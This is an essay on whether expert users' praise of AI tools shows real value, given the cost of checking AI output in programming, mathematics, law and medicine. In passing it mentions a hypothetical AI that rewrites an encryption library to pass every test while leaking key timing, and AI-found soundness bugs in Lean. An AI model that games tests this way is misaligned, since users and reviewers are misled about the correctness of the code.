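# Expert users, verification and the value of AI: does the argument from experts still inform the debate?

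## The argument from experts and the problem of checking

The argument from experts is that AI has real value because competent specialists say they benefit from it. Defenders of language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text, computer code and mathematical proofs on request) have long pointed to respected programmers and mathematicians who say the tools help them. Others argue that we now learn little from such reports, because the open question is who or what can check the output, and how much time and effort checking takes.

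The dispute has no founding text and is spread across blog posts, interviews and papers whose writers were often arguing about something else. Programmers such as Thomas Ptacek and Simon Willison have argued for listening to experienced users, while the rival view has no single leading advocate. Others, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, hold parts of both positions. Tao tells OpenAI (2026) that a literature search which once took hours or weeks now takes minutes, and that easier exploration makes room for "crazier things". He also thinks that AI has made ideas almost effortless to generate and moved the bottleneck to verification, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

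An early statement of the difficulty came from the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, whom Simon Willison (2024) quoted on a weblog on 27 April 2024. Kleppmann said language models were of so little use to him because the hardest and slowest parts of his job involved distinguishing between "ideas that are correct, and ideas that are plausible-sounding but wrong". He found models great at producing the second kind, but he already had enough of those. This is also expert testimony, but it supports the opposite conclusion from the enthusiasts' testimony. The difficulty would remain even if a model were right half the time, because Kleppmann would still have to separate the correct ideas from the wrong ones, and would have more of them to check.

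### What the argument claims

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A specialist can tell good work from bad in the specialist's own field.
2. The specialist has used AI on real work in that field and reports that it helped.
3. People with that skill are usually right about what helps them.
4. Therefore AI has real value.

The trouble starts with the word "value", because people use the argument to support three quite different conclusions:

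- AI is of some use: there are tasks on which somebody gains from it.
- AI makes experts more productive: over weeks of work, the gains exceed the time that experts spend on instructing the model, checking what comes back and repairing it.
- AI is valuable across the economy: people in general, most of whom are not experts in what they ask about, gain more than they lose.

One credible report is nearly enough to show that AI is of some use, and Tao's account of using it for literature searches is sufficient. OpenAI sells the product and published the interview, but there is little room for Tao to be mistaken, because a mathematician can open a suggested paper and see whether it bears on the problem.

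Productivity is harder to judge from the inside, since a large gain on one task can shrink to a modest gain on the whole job. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports that AI can often do in a few minutes what would have taken hours, but puts the overall gain in "doing math" at around 50%, though this is one person's estimate. Dynomight compares AI to a faster plane, which doesn't shorten the trip to the airport. Proving things is only part of the work. Someone still has to think of theorems worth proving, write them down and reorganise the result until it is clear, and AI remains bad at some of that.

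Applied to the economy as a whole, the argument has a deeper problem in its first premise. A specialist's report is credible because the specialist can tell good work from bad, but that ability also lets the specialist discard the bad output and keep the rest. Someone who asks a model about a lease or a rash usually lacks that ability. The report is therefore weak evidence about the model's value to people who can't check its output, unless some other practical check can replace the missing expertise.

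### Why checking is sometimes cheap

It takes about a minute to check that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes in a finished sudoku contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Filling the grid takes longer because the solver has to try candidates against all of those constraints together.

Factorisation works the same way. Suppose someone wants the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633. The obvious method, dividing by each prime in turn, succeeds at the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 89 × 97. With the 600-digit numbers common in RSA encryption, the multiplication still takes a split second, but the search is practically impossible. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on this difference. Cook, a mathematical consultant, concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking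 an answer is far easier than producing one.

In computer science, P is the class of problems whose answers are easy to find, and NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. Bonato's *The P vs NP problem* explains to lay readers the open question of whether the two classes differ. Finding an answer looks harder than checking one, but nobody has proved that it must be.

Much work is no easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives two examples where checking takes about as much work as doing the task: adding two 900-digit numbers and writing a data-processing program. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's medical example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. Expertise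 is of limited help here, because a doctor can judge whether the diet sounds plausible but can't know whether it works without seeing what happens to the people who follow it.

Long informal proofs can be hard even for experts to check. These are the ordinary proofs that mathematicians write for each other in prose and symbols, leaving out routine steps. The reader has to fill in those steps, and a single false one can invalidate the proof. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set AI companies ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem) from their own unreleased papers. In its initial test, a Google DeepMind system appeared to prove six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* adds that experts did not all agree on whether one of the six proofs was valid, even though it covered a single lemma and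 they were about as well qualified as any readers could be.

Language models make the problem worse in a specific way. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, observes that their results are plausible by construction, so errors don't announce themselves. Work that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, Cook writes, provided there is a way to identify the other 10%. Without one, a user with a hundred answers has to check a hundred answers, and if each check takes as long as doing the task, the model has saved nothing. (A later section turns this into formulas.)

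Wei notes, however, that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading every line. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. Wei points to the benchmarks that models have gone on to solve, but a test has to be easy to mark before anyone adopts it as a benchmark, so these examples would be easy to verify whether or not the law is true. Programmers and mathematicians, the experts people cite most, have unusually good ways of checking work. If the law is even roughly right, models would be unusually good at programming and mathematics for that reason, and these experts' reports would be accurate but a poor guide to other occupations.

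### Who or what does the checking

For most of the history of mathematics, mathematicians checked each other's work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate a thesis they first published with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago: people come to believe a theorem only after others have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their own work. That process depends on human attention, which is limited. They restated the thesis in response to OpenAI's release, in October 2026, of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution.

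Even before AI, expert reading involved a good deal of trust. No researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and journals they respect. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Readers can't rely on reputation in this way when a machine produces proofs by the hundred.

Programmers have automated part of their checking with test suites. A test suite is a collection of trial inputs, each paired with the program's expected behaviour, and a computer can run thousands of them quickly. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, likens each test to an experiment. A pass shows that the code is right under the conditions tried, but an untried input may still break it. Ordinary tests also don't look for certain faults. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the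 World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library so that it gives the right answer on every test, but the time it takes varies slightly with the secret key. An attacker who measured those times could learn something about the key. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working needs the same caution, because a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

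In code review, a person responsible for a project inspects each proposed change before it becomes part of the program, and can ask questions that no test covers, such as whether the change belongs in the project at all. But reviewers miss bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, exposed the private communications of millions of users and, by de Moura's account, survived two years of review.

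The remaining kind of checker is the proof assistant, software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, producing such a proof was very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI can now write formal proofs, which is why Kleppmann had changed position by the end of 2025. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal proof into mainstream software engineering, because a model's nonsense does no harm when a proof checker rejects it and makes the model try again. The complaint of 2024 was about who had to sort good output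 from bad, and a proof checker can do this for claims that somebody can state formally.

### What Lean checks

Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. De Moura, who naturally has a stake in its success, launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, by Hales's count, and any new proof can cite them. Here is a small theorem in Lean, modelled on an example in the beginner's guide *How to read Lean*:

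```
theorem difference_of_squares {R : Type} [CommRing R] (a b : R) :
    (a + b) * (a - b) = a^2 - b^2 := by ring
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim to be proved, and `difference_of_squares` is a name the author chose. The brackets declare that a and b belong to R, which may be any commutative ring. A commutative ring is roughly a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The equation on the second line is the formal statement itself. Everything after `:=` is the proof, here a call to `ring`, a small program that looks for proofs of algebraic identities.

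In Lean, the program `ring` has to construct a complete proof and pass it to the kernel, the small core of Lean that accepts or rejects each step. De Moura describes the kernel as a few thousand lines of code, short enough for people to audit completely. Even if a proof comes from an AI or a complicated, buggy program, the kernel should reject any faulty step. This lets a checker ignore the reputation of whoever wrote the proof.

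Lean's kernel does not check that a theorem's statement means what its name suggests. If the author added the assumption `(h : a = b)`, both sides of the equation would equal zero and the theorem would be worthless, but Lean would still accept it under the same name. Lean's reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

The kernel also does not check whether axioms are true. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and users can add their own. The tutorial *The Math Is Haunted* shows Lean rejecting a proof that 2 = 3, then adds an axiom that makes 2 = 3 provable. Any statement follows from a false axiom, including 1 = 0, the example in Lean's own textbook. Users can guard against this with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard, and any others need an explanation.

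The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In September 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) announced fixes for three soundness issues, flaws that could let Lean accept a false statement as proved, which adversarial testing with AI had found. According to Lean's release notes, the bogus proof from one kernel bug was also accepted by nanoda, an independent reimplementation of the kernel. Cook argues that such bugs matter little in practice, since an AI's proof would have to be wrong in exactly the way that exploits an unknown flaw. This is persuasive for accidental errors but less so for a system under pressure to get proofs accepted, and the Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file, and that a tool then compare what the AI has proved with that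 statement.

With those precautions, software can check the proof while people check the statement being proved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean. No referee is going to read all of that code, but people can read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long, and warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

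The same difficulty arises with programs, where a specification (a precise description of what the program must do) takes the place of the theorem statement. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into collision avoidance software that had a formal proof of correctness. The proof held for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, and Cook remarks that aircraft flying like that would not need collision avoidance software.

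## The case for listening to expert users

### Ptacek's essay

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, the programmer and security researcher Thomas Ptacek (2025) argued against some of the smartest people he knew, who thought AI was a fad. He admired them and conceded that they were smarter than he was, but he found their arguments unserious. The essay came out in early June 2025 and drew 695 comments on the forum Hacker News in two hours, according to Willison (2025). Ptacek later added that his main aim was to disrupt a stale argument between people who didn't know how the tools worked, rather than to convert anyone.

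Ptacek's claim covers only software. He is inclined to believe the sceptics in art, music and writing, so he accepts the argument from experts even where it counts against AI. For software, he cites his own experience of shipping programs since the mid-1990s in half a dozen languages.

Ptacek thinks many sceptics had tried the wrong thing. They asked ChatGPT for code, pasted it into their editor and found that it didn't work. Programmers who liked the tools were using agents, which are programs that let a model search a project's files, write new ones, compile the code, run the tests and try again. If a model in a chat window calls a function that doesn't exist, the programmer gets broken code. With an agent, the compiler rejects the code, the agent sends the error message back to the model, and the model corrects the mistake before the programmer sees it. This is why Ptacek calls hallucination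 more or less a solved problem in programming.

That is true only of mistakes that a compiler or an existing test can detect. Ptacek partly acknowledges this when he writes that an agent's strengths depend more on how its builder sets up compiling and testing than on how advanced the model is. So in the best-known defence of AI by a programmer, he already attributes much of its value to easy checking.

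He says programmers should catch the remaining mistakes by reading the code. "You've always been responsible for what you merge to main," he writes, where "main" is the shared version of a program. It doesn't bother him that models work partly at random, because they produce ordinary code that a programmer can read and understand. He read it line by line himself and merged almost nothing without edits.

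This settles who is responsible, but not how much code one person can review. Ptacek describes a programmer who sets 13 agents to work, makes coffee and comes back to 13 proposed changes. The programmer restarts three that are useless, gives five the sort of feedback a junior colleague would get, and merges the other five. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, had a similar experience that month. In *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025), he reports doing a lot more code review than programming, and enjoying it.

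Other programmers put the breakthrough later than Ptacek did. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) calls November 2025 the inflection point, especially for coding. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) reports having stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". If Karpathy is right, Ptacek's friends had a better case in June than he allowed. The two may have had different work in mind, since Karpathy talks about large and long tasks and Ptacek mostly about tedious ones. Still, respected programmers disagreed in the summer of 2025, so anyone deferring to them would have had to decide which ones to believe.

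### Reputation and vitamin C

Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, argued in an online discussion that credible professionals deserve weight when they say AI tools help them, if they earned their reputations before the tools existed. The timing matters because people who became famous by promoting AI have a financial reason to keep praising it, while people known for earlier work risk their reputations if their claims prove wrong.

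People do treat expertise as a reason to listen. In March 2026, Ptacek wrote another essay, this one on AI and the search for security flaws. In *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, Jericho (2026) gave Ptacek's long standing as a vulnerability researcher as the reason to listen, then said that Ptacek was right but had missed another major development. It seems sensible to listen to an expert and still look for what the expert missed.

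Someone in the same thread as Willison's argument objected that eminent people endorse bad ideas too, citing Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C. Willison answered that the experts in question were speaking within their own field.

Willison's answer is good, but harder to apply than it looks. Vitamin C is a chemical, and Pauling was one of the great chemists, but he couldn't use chemistry to establish whether patients got better. That takes clinical trials. Programmers likewise find it hard to judge their own productivity, which is why the research organisation METR has run trials on it (covered in a later section). Willison's answer therefore defends the claim "this code is good" much better than the claim "I am twice as productive".

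### Three cases from research

In *The QMA Singularity* (September 2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in his proof with Freek Witteveen. In QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, a quantum computer checks a proposed answer with some chance of error. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to know how far methods that treat the checking procedure as a black box can reduce the chance of rejecting a correct answer.

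The problem came down to a large matrix E that changes with an angle. Its largest eigenvalue is the highest probability of acceptance that any proposed answer can achieve. They needed to show that this number can't sit extraordinarily close to 1 over a wide range of angles and still be small elsewhere. Known theorems limit how abruptly polynomials, and ratios of polynomials, can change in this way, but the largest eigenvalue is in general neither. GPT-5 suggested looking at

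Tr[(I − E)⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λₙ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of E. An eigenvalue of 0.5 adds 2 to this sum, and an eigenvalue of 0.999999 adds a million. The sum therefore shows how close the largest eigenvalue is to 1, and because it is a ratio of polynomials, the theorems apply.

All this took about half an hour. The first answer came after five minutes, and Aaronson could tell it was wrong. In his published prompts, he objects that a later reply contradicted a recent result by Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery. GPT-5 didn't give a working function until after the eighth prompt. Aaronson and Witteveen then checked it without AI, which Aaronson says was easy. He thinks they would have solved the problem themselves given a week or two.

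Readers pointed out that GPT-5's function is a standard tool in the study of random matrices. Aaronson agreed that it should have been obvious, but replied that a machine which fills in what should have been obvious is a very big deal for research. One reader, Phillip Harris, then proposed a simpler function, the determinant of I − E, which is the product of all the (1 − λ) terms. It is nearly zero when any eigenvalue λ is nearly 1, and it is an ordinary polynomial. *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) uses the determinant and mentions GPT-5's function only in a note on the use of AI. Another reader, Sam Hopkins, had tried similar exchanges and mostly ended up with hidden bugs that took a long time to find.

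*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a puzzle about a cube of m × m × m points. From each point one can step in three directions, wrapping around at the edges. Knuth wanted a general way to divide all the steps into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which produced a short program for odd m after about an hour and 31 recorded attempts.

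Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked all fifty times. A computer can easily test one size by following the three routes and checking that they visit every point. But fifty successes don't prove a statement about all odd numbers. In his note, Knuth counted 1,012 round trips for m = 3 that also work for m = 5 when extended by a certain rule, but 16 of those fail at m = 7. So Knuth wrote a proof. Kim Morrison had a Lean version of it online by 4 March, four days after the date on Knuth's note. Knuth was glad to have it, because he had been "getting more errorprone lately".

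In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes doing almost nothing except asking ChatGPT questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. The paper concerns the number of different sums produced by adding every pair in a set of k whole numbers, including each number to itself. For example, {0, 1, 2} gives five sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2ᵏ are enough to produce every possible count of sums, and asked whether smaller numbers would do. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT had a construction in which the numbers grow only like k², the slowest growth possible. When k is 30, 2ᵏ is about a billion and k² is 900. Gowers spent "some time" convincing himself that the argument was correct.

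Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. ChatGPT built on a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, and again replaced exponential growth with polynomial growth. This took just under two hours, most of it spent writing up the results as papers.

Gowers has a Fields Medal and works in this part of mathematics, but he did not check the second result because he would have had to read Rajagopal's paper carefully first. He sent the first draft to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal, who had spent the previous summer on a closely related problem, judged the final version almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas. He said he would have been very proud to come up with the main idea after a week or two of pondering. Willison's condition that experts should speak within their own field is quite demanding here, since the relevant field was about as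 narrow as the topic of one student's paper.

### Which reports deserve weight

Ptacek quotes a friend who claims to be "sipping rocket fuel" while colleagues without AI seem to be standing still. The friend may be right, but readers can't check the claim. Aaronson published his prompts and the full chat, and Gowers gave timings to the second and linked to ChatGPT's papers. Such details let other people find fault, as Aaronson's readers promptly did. They also discourage exaggeration, because others will point out the mistake if a mathematician announces a wrong proof in public.

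A claim is also more convincing when the person making it would rather it were false. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. In 2025 he announced instant bans for anyone who submitted junk security reports, and OSnews quoted him as saying that the project had "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help". By February 2026 his view was mixed. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which he described a run of low-quality reports but also said that AI tools sometimes find flaws other tools have missed. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". He was working more than he ever had, and his wife was worried about his hours. That workload gives him good reason to want fewer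 reports, which makes his praise for them more convincing than a satisfied customer's.

Converted sceptics have a similar advantage. Knuth set ChatGPT twenty questions in 2023 and watched it make things up, according to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*. After the cube problem, he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions "one of these days". The mathematician Daniel Litt changed his mind more. In February 2025, he rated OpenAI's o3-mini-high as orders of magnitude less useful than an expert colleague, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025). A year later, after the First Proof challenge, he thought it very likely that the technology was "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

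Conversion stories do have a selection problem, because people who try AI again and still dislike it are less likely to write about it. Some capable people remain unconvinced. Ronacher was replying to Glyph, a programmer he respects a lot, whose experiences with AI had all been extremely bad. Ronacher attributes the difference to having learned to use the tools well. He may be right, but a defender can say that about any bad experience. Some of the difference may also come from the work itself, as Pixton (2026) suggests about mathematicians in *Large Language Models in Math*. Ptacek makes a better argument because he names something a sceptic can try, namely an agent that runs its own tests. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic of coding agents, did try. Willison quotes Woolf's complaint that he kept trying to break the models with tasks that would take him months, and they kept doing them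 correctly.

### What experts notice

Benchmarks now measure much of what models can do, but they don't measure what a model is like to work with, which is one reason to keep listening to expert users such as Aaronson and Gowers. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter discusses two models that solved five of six olympiad problems and tied for 27th place with 46 students. As a mathematics professor who had used such models for years, Vatter also knew that they often failed at basic logic in a way that no student with those marks would.

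Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In his own conversations with ChatGPT, approaches often sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. ChatGPT would also say it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which was encouraging until it had happened five times without progress. A list of solved problems can't show this, because it leaves out the failures. Gowers suspects that models do well by trying many fairly standard ideas very fast, and that people are still better at sensing which ideas to abandon.

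He also notes that the most famous problems solved by AI have mostly called for an example or a counterexample. This may be partly because such answers are quick to check. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, observes that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, was hard to find but quick to check. A system that makes many attempts benefits greatly when it can immediately detect which ones failed.

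Experts can point out where else this is true. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, the company's 20-year-old software. The agent ran around 120 experiments, and the resulting version was 53% faster on benchmarks. Liquid already had 974 tests, and Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without them. Another programmer hoping for the same result would benefit from checking how many tests their software has before choosing a model.

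Ptacek's March 2026 essay does something similar for computer security. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ptacek gives several reasons why agents are so good at finding exploitable flaws. One is that they know vast amounts of source code. Another is that an exploit either works or fails, so an agent can test its own attempts and keep going for as long as anyone lets it. A working exploit shows that the flaw is real, but someone like Stenberg still has to read the report, decide how serious the flaw is and repair the code.

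## The case that verification is now the question

Someone could believe everything that Ptacek, Aaronson and Gowers report and still think that one more report like theirs would teach us little. That view combines three claims, which people often run together although each needs its own evidence:

- Most people in the debate already accept that AI is of some use to experts, so another expert's praise changes few minds.
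- Experts are the users best able to catch a model's mistakes, so their success doesn't show what happens to people who can't.
- The cost of checking differs greatly between fields, and it now does much to decide where AI pays.

### What sceptics already concede

Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* is a very hostile reply to Ptacek, but it concedes that AI has some use. Its author, who runs a technical consultancy, watched videos of people programming with AI and thought it would help with "a non-trivial subset of problems that are tedious". For example, a programmer can lose five hours to the advanced equivalent of a missing semicolon, which a model can sometimes point out at once.

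Ludicity disputes the testimony of Ptacek's friend who was "sipping rocket fuel" and who, Ptacek says, has no reason to lie. Ludicity answers that people also say false things because they are confused or excited, and describes talking to more than 150 professionals in about a year. Some of the programmers among them made Ludicity feel slow by comparison, but never because of their AI tools. So the two writers disagree about how large the gains are, and another enthusiastic testimonial won't settle the disagreement.

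Glyph, the programmer whom Ronacher was answering, is harder to persuade. In *I Think I'm Done Thinking about genAI For Now*, Glyph admits to having no compelling evidence against colleagues who get on well with AI, and calls the bad experiences on the other side "barely even anecdata". Glyph then read the development history of a piece of login software that a self-described sceptic had built with AI. Glyph assumed, for the sake of argument, that this way of working was efficient, legal and easy on the climate, and still found the thought of it nauseating, so another testimonial to its efficiency would not answer the objection. Glyph enjoys code review because colleagues learn from it, whereas a model goes on making the same mistakes.

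Other critics have moved to a similar position. MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025) lists, as one view held by reasonable people, that AI is exceedingly valuable for a narrow use and mostly hype beyond it. Hackaday's *AI For The Skeptics* (2026) is by a writer who mocked AI-written software three years earlier and now thinks simply dismissing it is "no longer appropriate". Even Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, grants that there is "clear value" in coding.

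### Why experts are a special case

Willison has promoted these tools energetically, but he doesn't think everyone would get the results he does. In a podcast interview he wrote up in November (Willison, 2026), he said his engineering skills are "the reason I can operate these things so fast". He had trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software good enough for other people to use.

Ludicity's reply gives an example of those skills in use. The programmer Nat Bennett gave an AI a couple of sentences of instruction, and it fixed the biggest performance problem in Bennett's application. It also made "an insane decision about exceptions", which are how a program handles errors. Bennett already had a fair idea of how to solve the problem and could see that the other change was bad, whereas someone who noticed only that the application was faster would have kept both changes.

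Jamie Brandon, a programmer who blogs at Scattered Thoughts, came closer to being misled. He was writing a survey of how programming languages replace code while a program is running, and asked Claude and ChatGPT how the language Erlang treats old code that the program still refers to. Both gave the same detailed but wrong explanation, with examples. Brandon noticed because he vaguely remembered the right answer. He adds that people who bluff usually give themselves away by avoiding details, whereas models are very good at making details up. Readers who don't know a subject often rely on that kind of clue, so losing it hurts them most.

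Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes two ways such users can fail. They may not know what a good answer looks like, and they may not recognise that something has gone wrong. Iaso, in *Rolling the ladder up behind us*, gives an example of both. People who have built an app with AI post online that "some users claim they can see other people's stuff", and ask what kind of developer to hire. They learned of the fault from their users, and they don't know who could fix it. Iaso's example comes from posts on Twitter and Reddit, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

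In Curmudgucation's *AI Is Not For Amateurs* (2026), the education blogger Peter Greene describes a man who used AI for advice on managing his cancer and, by Greene's account, died because of it. The advice was badly wrong, and the man's son later published oncologists' responses to it. Greene concludes that AI is "only really safe to use if you are already an expert". One death can't support a rule that broad, but it does show why an oncologist's satisfaction with AI would be a poor guide to what happens to patients who use it.

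Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. In an account published by Boston University, a scientist asks colleagues for advice about AI-written code. The group are computational biologists with little background in developing Python software, and they had only spot-checked the code's output, without examining the code itself. They may know the biology very well, but they are close to laypeople when judging whether the program is sound.

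People also don't always check AI output when they could. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though this counts anyone who has ever done so, perhaps for something trivial. *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output* (Sutter) cites a 2023 study in which an AI tool's incorrect assessments of mammograms swayed radiologists at every level of experience. So a competent checker has to be able to find the mistakes and actually look for them.

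### An illustration with invented numbers

A report can be strong evidence about one question and no evidence about another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, makes this exact. We multiply the odds on a claim by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. All the probabilities below are made up.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is useful or useless to experts. If it is useful, a respected programmer who tries it has a 0.9 chance of reporting favourably. If it is useless, the chance is still 0.3, because some programmers overrate new tools. A favourable report is therefore three times as likely if AI is useful, and it raises the probability that AI is useful from 50% to 75%. Three independent favourable reports would raise it to 96%, and a fourth would add only about two points. Real reports add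 less, because the programmers use the same few models and read each other's posts.

Now suppose the person instead wants to know whether AI is worth using only when a competent checker reviews the output, or also without one. The expert is a competent checker and should do well in either case. The probability of a favourable report is therefore about the same under both hypotheses, say 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1, so such reports don't change the odds, however many arrive.

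A measured gain among people who could not check the output would be much more informative. Suppose a study would have a 0.7 chance of finding this gain if AI is useful without someone to check it. If it isn't, the chance might still be 0.2, because a study can count finished documents and miss the errors in them. The likelihood ratio would be 3.5, which would raise a 50% probability that AI is useful without checking to 78%.

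| Claim | Evidence | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful to experts | An expert's favourable report | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| AI pays even without a competent checker | An expert's favourable report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| AI pays even without a competent checker | A measured gain among people who could not check | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |

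The assumption most open to challenge is that an expert's report is equally likely either way. A model that rarely made mistakes would please experts and also be safer for everyone else, so the report should be some evidence. If the chances of such a report were 0.9 and 0.8 in the two cases, it would raise a 50% probability only to 53%.

Asking in general whether AI is worth using without a checker is also artificial, because the answer could easily be yes for a company logo and no for a cancer treatment.

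### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, bases an economic forecast on such differences in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, May 2026). Earlier computers, he argues, mostly helped people calculate or find things faster. A spreadsheet could pass on bad inputs but didn't invent arithmetic, and a search engine could return irrelevant pages but didn't make up sources. AI writes the memo or program itself and can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Its output is a draft that needs checking wherever someone has to answer for the result.

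Frey calls this the "verification tax". The net productivity gain is the time saved on producing the draft minus the time spent checking it. He expects AI to speed up work where errors have minor consequences and outputs are easy to test. Where errors have serious consequences and correctness is hard to observe, he expects people to shift from doing the job to certifying it. He cites the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that human capacity to check becomes the limit as the cost of doing the work falls towards zero.

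How easily work can be tested is separate from how much harm its errors do, so a job can be easy to test even though its errors are serious, or the reverse. In an example from Cook, a recommendation engine that occasionally suggests the wrong thing loses a few sales, so nobody needs to check each suggestion. An occasional error in aircraft collision avoidance software could be catastrophic, which may justify even the great expense of a formal proof. Shoer (2026), in *The "Generative AI" Post*, warns that people who think narrowly about code and mathematical proofs, where software can catch many errors, can easily assume that the same success extends to all knowledge work.

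Frey's evidence supports his argument only weakly. He contrasts two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised customer support workers' productivity by about 14% on average, and novices gained most. In the other, METR's trial, experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI. He attributes the difference largely to how easy the outputs were to evaluate. But the studies also differed in their workers, tasks and tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of checking. Frey himself also says the customer support gains came partly from the assistant spreading good practices quickly.

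Frey's legal example supports his argument less well than he suggests. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion containing citations that an AI had fabricated, and the opposing lawyers caught them. Frey argues that people who check AI still need the expertise it was supposed to replace. They do need it to judge whether a case supports an argument, but they can find out whether the case exists with a database search and very little legal skill. The firm had plenty of expertise and still missed errors that were easy to find. So the effort of checking varies even within one document, and people may not check even when it is easy.

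In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, helps to explain such lapses. People generally know when something they are writing is done, but people who check don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so they don't know when to stop. Airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. People also become less vigilant when automation usually performs well. If that holds for language models, a more accurate model will make fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

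Feigh adds that the existing studies don't establish a universal verification "tax". In his conclusion, Frey calls for records of where claims come from, audit trails and clear standards of diligence, all of which would make checking easier. His forecast of disappointing productivity growth depends both on how much work checking takes today and on his judgement that institutions will put these measures in place slowly.

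### "You must verify it, so it is useless"

Some writers go much further than Frey. In the Futurism magazine article *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) reports Feigh's argument and ends by calling AI "simply much more trouble than it's worth". That conclusion is Wilkins's own, as Feigh argues only that checking often offsets the gains, and also cites research that found real productivity improvements in office work.

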